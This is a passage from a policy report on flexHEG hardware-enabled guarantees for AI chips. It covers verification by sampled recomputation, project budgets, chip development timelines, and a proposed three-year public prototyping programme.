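Together, these come to between 42 and 92 person-years, or more if the complex rules prove difficult. If each person-year costs $250,000, the salaries would be about $10 million to $23 million. The rest of the budget would have to cover equipment, manufacturing, red teams and combining the four results.

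The third project involves the most research. The AI chip or its host computer would declare each operation before it happened. For example, it might declare that the chip was about to multiply two tables of numbers and store the answer in a certain part of memory. The guarantee processor would then read a few of the stored numbers and recalculate them. Multiplying two tables with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes a billion multiplications, but checking ten entries of the answer takes only 10,000. A small processor could therefore check a sample of a much faster chip's work.

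This method fails if the operator can falsify what the guarantee processor reads from memory. Petrie and Aarne want the team to work out how hard it would be to fake a whole record when the memory readings are unreliable but the network traffic is genuine. Mathematicians could start on that before any hardware exists. The team would also need to measure exactly when a chip changes its memory, because the declaration has to arrive in time.

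Each project depends on the ones before it, although teams could develop many parts in parallel. Petrie and Aarne say that if recording every operation proves impractical, the enclosure and the processor could still protect a simpler workload classifier. This partly answers the worry about building the wrong thing, since a failed project wouldn't make the others useless.

Petrie and Aarne think deployment could come within two to four years, through new firmware or retrofitted components, if the parts fit easily into current servers. Otherwise, deployment would have to wait for chip designers to add the parts.

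So far, flexHEG has received much less money than the plan calls for. *Can hardware save us from software*, an undated LessWrong post, reports that flexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024 and that an early prototype was successfully demonstrated that month. No flexHEG project was active when the post appeared, so the four projects are still a plan.

### How long new silicon would take

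Ansari cites a development estimate of 18 months to four years, which comes from CNAS's January 2024 report. He allows four more years for the chips to spread, so the total is 5.5 to 8 years from when the firms commit engineers to the work, rather than from when someone publishes a proposal.

CNAS's 18-month estimate looks optimistic for a new chip. Serge Leef, then a programme manager at DARPA, said in I-Connect007's *DARPA Seeks to Make Scalable On-Chip Security Pervasive* that designing a modern chip can take six to nine months, and twice as long if it has to be secure. At the upper end, the design alone would take 18 months, leaving no time for manufacture or testing. The estimate is more plausible for extending features that AI chips already have, which is what CNAS mainly proposes.

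Halfacree, in *The COSMIC Project Aims to Deliver a CHERI-Powered Open Source Secure Enclave*, reports that two specialist organisations, working with the UK government, have allowed three years to build a protected area that chipmakers can add to their processors. They are starting from an existing design, OpenTitan, and expect to finish by 2028. If a team with an existing design needs three years, a guarantee processor for AI chips is unlikely to be ready much sooner.

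Petrie and Aarne's range of 3.7 to 7.9 years also has two parts, one to four years to change all the leading chip designs and then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the older chips to stop mattering for frontier AI. The second part assumes companies keep buying chips at the recent pace. If purchases slow, older chips without the new hardware will matter for longer, and no prototype can shorten that wait.

CNAS proposes using the time to introduce the features in stages. Firmware could first add a basic licence to exported chips, later hardware could reveal tampering, and the generations after that could resist it more strongly. Each stage would be useful in some setting, and red teams could test it before anyone relied on it against a more capable opponent. CNAS also suggests a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of today's AI chips, which would produce some of the evidence builders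 want without anyone having to build anything.

### A three-year public programme

Ammann and Dalrymple propose a public programme to take the flexHEG idea from paper to a mature prototype in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, an essay in a collection from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. The programme would have a budget of about $30 million over three years and aim for readiness level 5 or 6, which means a prototype that works in realistic conditions. Industry would then develop the prototype into a product and agree on common standards.

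Ammann and Dalrymple argue that AI companies and chipmakers won't build the technology in time, because no single firm has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives. They also advise against spreading the money over unconnected academic grants, which they expect would lead to slow progress on hardware far from the frontier. They instead suggest either DARPA, which typically funds several teams to explore competing ideas, or a Focused Research Organization, which may be able to move faster because it is usually a single non-profit team with a fixed technical goal and a deadline.

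The budget fits Petrie and Aarne's estimates. Their 42 to 92 person-years of work would employ 14 to 31 people for three years and, on the same assumption about salaries, leave $7 million to $20 million for everything else. That probably wouldn't pay for a new chip made with the most advanced process, since the masks alone could use it up. The programme would therefore have to rely on programmable chips, retrofitted servers or an older manufacturing process. Dalrymple originated flexHEG, so the agreement between these plans is not independent evidence that the budget is sufficient.

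A Focused Research Organization makes sense if the design is already right and speed is the main problem. Uncertainty about which claims states will want to verify favours the DARPA model, in which one team could build a guarantee processor while another developed network taps or a simpler meter. Splitting $30 million between teams would leave each with less to spend, and the programme might end with several partial prototypes instead of one complete system. The programme could limit that risk by giving every team a small first-year budget and reserving most of the money for the designs that do best against a red team.
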